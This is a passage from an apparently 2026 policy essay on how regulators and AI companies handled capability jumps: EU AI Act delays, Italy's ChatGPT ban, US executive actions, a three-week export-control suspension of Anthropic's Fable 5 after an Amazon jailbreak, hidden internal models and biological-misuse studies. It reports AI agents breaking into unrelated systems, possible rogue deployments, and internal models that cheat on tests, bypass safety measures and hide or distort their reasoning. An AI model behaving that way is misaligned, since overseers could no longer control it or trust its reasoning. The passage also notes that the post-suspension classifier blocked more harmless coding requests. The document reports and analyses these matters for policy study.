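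The Act's high-risk duties, which were not a response to ChatGPT, have fared worse. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the European standards bodies were late in producing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Employers who screen applicants with AI will therefore come under these duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. A surprising model did not cause this delay, since the standards would have been late even if AI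 had not improved at all.

Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators responded by adding a ban on "nudification" apps to the same Omnibus, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. New rules usually take several years, but this one took about eleven months because a suitable bill was already on its way through.

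### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority acted first. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The authority did not need a new law because it was enforcing the EU's privacy regulation, which had applied since 2018. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little about the data it collected, and did not check their ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people.

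Access returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more about its use of data, given Europeans a way to object to it, and asked users to confirm that they were old enough. Children could easily get past the age check, but the other changes improved privacy. The investigation continued until December 2024, when the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested in court.

The ban's effect on users was brief. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The order won concessions from the company but probably kept few determined people from the chatbot for long. It also did not address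 the problems ChatGPT was causing in Italian schools, because a privacy regulator has no power over them.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, which took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator could move quickly because it had already regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and no legislature had to vote. The rules require providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and they forbid content that challenges the state. In response to comments on the draft, the regulator dropped a requirement that companies retrain a model within three months of a forbidden answer, and it exempted systems that the public cannot use.

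OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the search company Baidu opened its own chatbot to the general public only at the end of August. China is therefore the only case here in which the rules came before wide availability, although some people reached foreign services through workarounds. The government achieved this by deciding when companies could launch. But much of what it protected in those months was its control over what people read, and delaying launches works equally well for that purpose and for public safety.

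### American orders, a state law and an accord

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The AGORA database of AI policies now lists the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as defunct.

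Claude Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to change its position in under two months. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release (PPC Land). He may have come close to not signing it. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state outlet quoting Politico, the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called him to warn that the order would slow innovation, which surprised staff who had thought Sacks supported it.

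*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that same week, along with visits by OpenAI's chief executive to congressional leaders and an OpenAI proposal to build a federal framework out of recent state laws. Kingdon's three streams seemed to have met, but no federal statute has followed. Shocks have led to a good deal of draft legislation in Washington, but so far the only results have been executive action and voluntary promises.

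California had already passed the kind of law OpenAI wanted to copy. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to prepare safety plans and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 took two legislative sessions and a failed bill to produce, so no single shock explains it. It was also easier to comply with and defend than SB 1047.

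The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) followed a series of incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a September poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. On 29 September, five weeks before congressional elections, six companies promised in the accord to adopt internal controls, use independent auditors and work to stop their models from hacking into systems unintentionally.

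The companies' promises had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government's AI task force had 120 days from early October to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its report is therefore due at about the same time as the January deadline.

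### Speed against durability

| Response | Months from ChatGPT to taking effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 4 | Lifted after four weeks, once OpenAI had made changes |
| China's generative AI measures | 8.5 | Extended by labelling rules in 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 11 | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 | Not postponed by the Omnibus |
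| California's SB 53 | 37 | In effect since January 2026 |
| White House Accord | 46 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | 60 | Postponed from August 2026 |

The three quickest responses each came from an authority that already had the power it needed. In the United States, that meant an executive order, which the next president could revoke with a signature. Laws that had to pass a legislature took about three years or more, and repealing them would take another vote. China's rules came quickly, and they were also lasting because no rival party could take office and repeal them. Counting the months until a law takes effect somewhat overstates the delay, since companies begin to prepare once they know the text. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks before any law required it.

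The timeline supports the claim that statutes lag behind technology, known as the pacing problem. ChatGPT put general-purpose models at the centre of the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, as the theory of focusing events would predict. But companies had no duties under the Act until 32 months after ChatGPT came out, and in that time OpenAI released GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

### Three days of Fable 5

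The fastest intervention, in June 2026, was also the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic released Fable 5, its Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking, on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the date several times and the government had not objected. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

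On Friday at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down. In a letter at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department barred access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for trusted defenders.

### What the government wanted

Officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts can both be true, since a company that thinks a flaw is minor will probably decline to withdraw its main product over it.

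The government had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China might copy the model by training on its outputs. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After officials had approved a list of Mythos users, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to it, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The company had also spent the spring in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

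At one point officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Security researchers told Herrera and Nolan that no such safeguards exist for any model. If the government had kept to this demand, it could never have lifted the order. Applying the same demand to everybody would have stopped all releases.

### What changed and what it cost

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing resources for joint research.

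The suspension affected other companies too. OpenAI limited access to its next model after talks with the White House, but objected that this should not become the normal process, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the wider release to July. One person familiar with the order told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime". Officials have since written evaluation rules for frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reported in August that they were keeping the rules private and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies would get ahead. While the rules are private, companies cannot prepare for the evaluations and outsiders cannot judge whether they are any good.

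Anthropic's customers lost the model for 19 days, and firms that had built it into their software had to find every place they used it. Defenders lost Mythos 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some partners could probably use Mythos Preview instead. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed an open letter against the order, argued that hurting attackers this way also hurts defenders. When Fable 5 came back, the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often, including routine coding and debugging.

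The financial damage seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central estimate of Anthropic's value. It lowered its estimated chance of a stock market listing by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and predicted that most of the effect would reverse once the order ended. Anthropic listed in November. The forecast leaves out the effect on foreign customers, who now know that the US government can cut off their access within a day.

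### Whether the fast response was a good one

Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom the company showed Amazon's report, also thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

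Officials did not know that on Friday afternoon, and it may have been reasonable to act before they did. A simple rule for such decisions is:

**suspend if (chance that the bypass is serious × harm it would cause) > cost of suspending**

If a suspension costs $500 million and a serious bypass of a Mythos-class model would cause $20 billion of damage (both figures are invented), suspending is worth it when the chance of a serious bypass is above 2.5%. An official who had just heard from Amazon and five other companies could easily believe it was. But that estimate should have dropped sharply once somebody ran the same requests through older models, which takes days at most. This reasoning therefore supports a short suspension much better than an 18-day one. It also supports suspending only Fable 5, because Mythos 5 went to vetted partners and had few safeguards to bypass.

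The order's legal basis was also weak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Congress had not passed such a statute, so ten days after choosing a voluntary review, the government used the strongest power it had.

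### The four quantities

The table uses months unless it gives days. For the EU, the count starts with GPT-3 in June 2020, and serious work begins with the French draft of May 2022. For American review, it starts in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, the first clear warning about hacking. Work began around 21 April, when Anthropic says it started discussing the June order with officials, and is counted as finished in early August, when the White House went through its private evaluation framework with the companies. For the Fable 5 suspension, the count starts at the release, because Anthropic said at the time that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

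| Response | Start delay | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 23 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 32 |
| Italy's order and OpenAI's changes | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| China's generative AI measures | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| US review of models that can hack | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 2 days | 1 day | 0 | 0 | 3 days |

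If the EU had begun its work when GPT-3 was released and taken just as long, its exposed period would have been nine months. Lawmakers could have made this large improvement without a slower release, by paying attention to a model that developers were already using. The rules would still have come after ChatGPT, because the work took 38 months and GPT-3 came out only 29 months before ChatGPT.

American officials finished their review sooner after a startling model appeared than any legislature has finished a statute. Mythos Preview prompted them to start, and because Anthropic restricted the model, they had two months before a public version arrived. They spent those months deciding whether to have a review at all, so when Amazon called, nobody had agreed how to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

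During the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored high on ease of use and ease of discovery, since it needed little more than rephrasing a question and outsiders found it within two days. On Anthropic's evidence, it would have scored close to zero for going beyond existing tools and low for the range of attacks it enabled. A method that is easy to find is not very dangerous if it enables nothing new. With that scale and a few older models to test against, officials could probably have settled the matter over the weekend.

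## Models that companies keep to themselves

Researchers at Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak within two days because they could use the model. When a company keeps its strongest model for its own staff, nobody else can test it, and the company may be using it to build the next one. The next model could then be released without the public having seen any of the steps that led to it.

### How a hidden model prepares a larger jump

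Suppose that a company's best model improves steadily, and that whenever the company releases a model, it releases its best one. The jump that the public sees is then:

**jump at release = points gained per month × months since the last release**

If a hypothetical company's models improve by 2 points a month and it releases one every 3 months, each public model is 6 points better than the last. If it releases nothing for a year, the next public model is 24 points better, even though progress inside the company was just as smooth.

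The effect on everyone else depends on what the company tells them. Suppose the first clear warning of a dangerous ability comes from a model scoring 150 or more, the ability arrives at 160, and the response takes 15 months from the first warning. The company's last public model scored 148, so its internal models reach 154 after 3 months and 160 after 6. The table counts months from that release.

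| What the company does | First warning | Wide access | Response ready | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases its best model every 3 months | 3 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Releases nothing for a year but publishes its test results every 3 months | 3 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Releases and publishes nothing for a year | 12 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

In the second row, people hear about the ability as early as in the first but get it six months later, and that delay is an adaptation buffer. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview after announcing the model. In the third row, the company is just as restrained, but nobody starts adapting until everyone already has the ability.

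The hypothetical company gains 2 points a month whatever it does with its models, but a real company can use a hidden model to help develop its successor, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each month of secrecy may then add more points than the month before.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to two or three full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

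According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

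In the summer, public models made Mythos Preview look like a single step up, with the usual pace before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this account no longer holds once internal models are added to the graph. Keeping those models private had therefore hidden part of the acceleration. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

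Another objection is that AI's help with research may explain much less of Anthropic's acceleration. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The break shows up in public scores alone. Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

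Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. One interviewed researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but the report redacts what it was.

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Where *s* is the share of the old pace that came from computing power, doubling the total pace requires:

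**speed-up in algorithms = (2 − s) ÷ (1 − s)**

If *s* is between a third and a half, the answer is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra rounds this to between 4 and 9 times, then raises it to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain from internal models at about 12 times. These figures are all very uncertain, but they suggest how valuable a hidden model could be to the company that has it.

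### Five points, in months

METR's graph also shows when most Anthropic employees could use each internal model. In a November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the graph to calculate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models for every day from late February, when an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside the company, to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points. The average was 5.4 if the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 count as a gap, and 4.5 on another count.

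Dividing points by the pace of progress converts them to months. dprkay reads METR's recent trend as about 29 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. The other two rows use the ends of METR's interval.

| Points a year | Gap of 4.5 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the old pace) | 3.6 months | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 23 (1.5 times the old pace) | 2.3 months | 2.6 months | 2.8 months |
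| 29 (1.9 times) | 1.9 months | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 43 (2.8 times) | 1.3 months | 1.4 months | 1.5 months |

The public was therefore about two months behind Anthropic's staff at Anthropic's actual pace of progress. Anyone who had planned on the old pace would have found the internal models about four months ahead of what they expected.

The gap varied widely around its average. It was about 8 points on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On two other dates, dprkay notes, an internal model was only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of the public one, or three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Much of the gap was also public knowledge. Mythos Preview was secret for about six weeks, and for the next two months people outside Project Glasswing knew of it but could not use it.

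The lead inside the company was probably larger than calculated at times, because a small team may use a model before most employees can. But the calculation may overstate the gap at other times, because it compares only with Anthropic's own public models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the public some of the missing ability from late April.

A gap in index points may also exaggerate the difference in useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on such indexes with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts implied that AI could do tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. Measuring the models on real work would better show what the public is missing, but only the companies can do that.

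### Staff who doubt that their best models can be released

The gap may have widened since. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

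The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or make it misleading.

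Some staff think researchers can fix these problems, some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first training stage of a recent model to allow for more security work.

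The sources are anonymous, and the article does not measure how common their view is. But nobody disputes that the companies have much stronger unreleased models, since they have published some of those models' results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians got a very clear warning from these announcements, but a hospital's security team could learn much less from them about what the same models could do to its network.

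Anthropic's reply is also right that models kept inside a company can be dangerous. Unreleased models carried out the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Earlier in the year, METR studied the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people knowing. Keeping the strongest models for internal use would protect the public from criminals who want to use them, but the danger inside the companies would remain, and most outsiders would lose the chance to notice it.

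### A wait, a public test or a long slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

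*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or internal use as well as releases. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. This period might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

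The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the wait but would count it from public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building a more powerful one. On this argument, a monitor that can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon can't be relied on to catch agents corrupting the next model's training data. Brinton similarly proposes that laboratories use only public models for their own research.

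Patel also expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't speed up research, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and cloud companies, and training the model to make slides. Once models start replacing office workers, each release could also anger the public. Customers are also becoming less important to the companies. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

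The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants much more time than either proposal would give. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland and colleagues welcome the waiting period but project that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day trial, if it continued throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

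The project doesn't expect anyone to work out with confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help. It thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than the American lead over China, so China would probably have to agree to it. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

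Much of the disagreement with Amodei depends on how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, a country with a modest lead can use that lead to do the work, and a treaty is less urgent. If alignment takes ten years, a 90-day wait hardly matters. The project's plan requires China to agree and each side to be able to check what the other is doing. Those conditions are hard to meet, but that is no reason to think the short wait would be enough.

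### Is public release a good test?

Patel's rule clearly discourages secrecy more than Amodei's does, because a company can't use a model for research while keeping it from the public. Under Amodei's wait, a company could hold a model back for 90 days, use it to help build a successor, and then repeat the process, without telling anyone. Four rounds would take a year, and if METR's recent trend continued, the public could by then be 29 points behind, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace. The waits would slow the company's progress somewhat.

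A model too risky for the public is not always too risky to build its successor. If staff distrust a model because it hides its reasoning or cheats, it is too risky for both, since it could do the same in the company's own data centre. But another model might be honest with its developers and still be one that a determined criminal could talk into helping with a weapon. A company could reasonably keep that model from the public and let staff use it, because its researchers aren't trying thousands of prompts to break the safeguards.

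Ninety days of customer use without incident would not show that a model was safe for research either. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) doubts the essay on this point, though he finds the rest very convincing. Customers mostly ask for help with essays and code, which gives a model few chances to tamper with its successor. Its good behaviour with them is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had those chances.

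Release also has drawbacks for everybody else. In the first table, the company that releases its best model every three months leaves people exposed for twice as long as the one that holds back and publishes its results. Patel would give companies time to build filters first, but filters can fail, and rivals can copy a released model. An earlier release could therefore also lead to an open-weight model with the same ability sooner. Patel would let the public version refuse advanced AI research, to stop foreign rivals from using it while American companies wait.

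That exception weakens the warning. The hidden model is so important because it can do AI research, which the public version would refuse to do. Fable 5's filters also kept ordinary customers from using its hacking ability. Even an identical model would achieve less in public, because outside users have less computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than outside users do.

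Patel expects companies to hide their models partly because they risk a public backlash, and hopes that releasing the models would alert the public and governments. Anger after a release could lead to better rules, but it could also produce another hasty order like the Fable 5 suspension. Companies would rather avoid both, so their reluctance to release models isn't by itself a good argument against the rule.

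A release informs society only if people use the model and study it. GPT-3 was available for 29 months without schools taking notice, while Mozilla learned a great deal from Opus 4.6 in two weeks. Ninety days of access would give teams like Mozilla's a useful start, but it would do little for volunteers with years of unresolved bug reports, or for lawmakers who needed more than three years to write and apply a statute.

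### Telling the public without releasing the model

METR showed that a few people with the right access can learn things that millions of customers cannot, though they may not be free to share all of it. Companies have begun to publish some measurements themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, who had published the same curve for OpenAI. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits and cross each one only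 when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Loss is hard for outsiders to misread, but it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the numbers. While METR was inside Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny.

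*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

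METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. Under Amodei's proposal, a model could have finished a 90-day wait and spent three weeks helping to build its successor before the public learned of METR's assessment.

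## Biological misuse before defences are ready

METR asked what a company's models might do against its wishes. An obedient model can also be dangerous if its user wants to hurt people. Researchers worry most about biology, because a virus that spreads from person to person can kill far more people than its makers could reach themselves.

Slow adoption offers little protection against biological misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to protect jobs, but they accept in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt the technology.

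### The argument as a sum

The argument starts with an AI system that gives untrained people help that only specialists could give before. A few of those people would use it to cause harm. The defences that would stop them take years to build, and until they are ready, attacks can succeed that would later fail:

**expected successful attacks = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × exposed period in years**

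Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups a year try to start an epidemic with AI's help, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding until the defences are ready. Over three years of exposure, the expected number of successful attacks is 2 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.06, or roughly a 6% chance of a catastrophe. Adding eight months of exposure, as a capability jump did in the first invented case, would raise the expected number to about 0.073.

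If each success killed a million people, the expected loss over the three years would be 60,000 deaths, but there would be a 94% chance of no successes. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The estimate should also count only the risk that AI adds. If the same groups would have had a 0.4% chance without AI, then AI accounts for 0.036 of the 0.06 expected successes.

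Nobody knows the real numbers, and there are few historical cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Both cases suggest that a lack of skill has stopped such attacks more often than a lack of motive, so the risk depends heavily on whether AI can supply the skill.

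### Two studies of novices

The best evidence comes from two studies that used models from the middle of 2025, and their results look contradictory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

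A laboratory trial had much less alarming results. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were trained in safety and chatbot use, but not in laboratory work. The tasks modelled the stages of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots, with safety filters off, and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the central tasks.

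So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Participants in both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

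Some readers took the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation. They and colleagues from the nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One stage required participants to choose the right materials from a list, a computer task rather than a hands-on one. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, but only 29 of them had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

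Wrong advice from the chatbots was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% is an upper limit, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed anyway. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with a current model. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on novices' inexperience as a defence at all.

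Anthropic's own trial of Mythos Preview offers some reassurance about more recent models. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, no participant produced a plan for a catastrophe that expert graders judged both credible and much improved by the model. One of the main reasons was that the model was bad at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and that reason would no longer apply to a model that was better at this.

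### What developers and officials did about it

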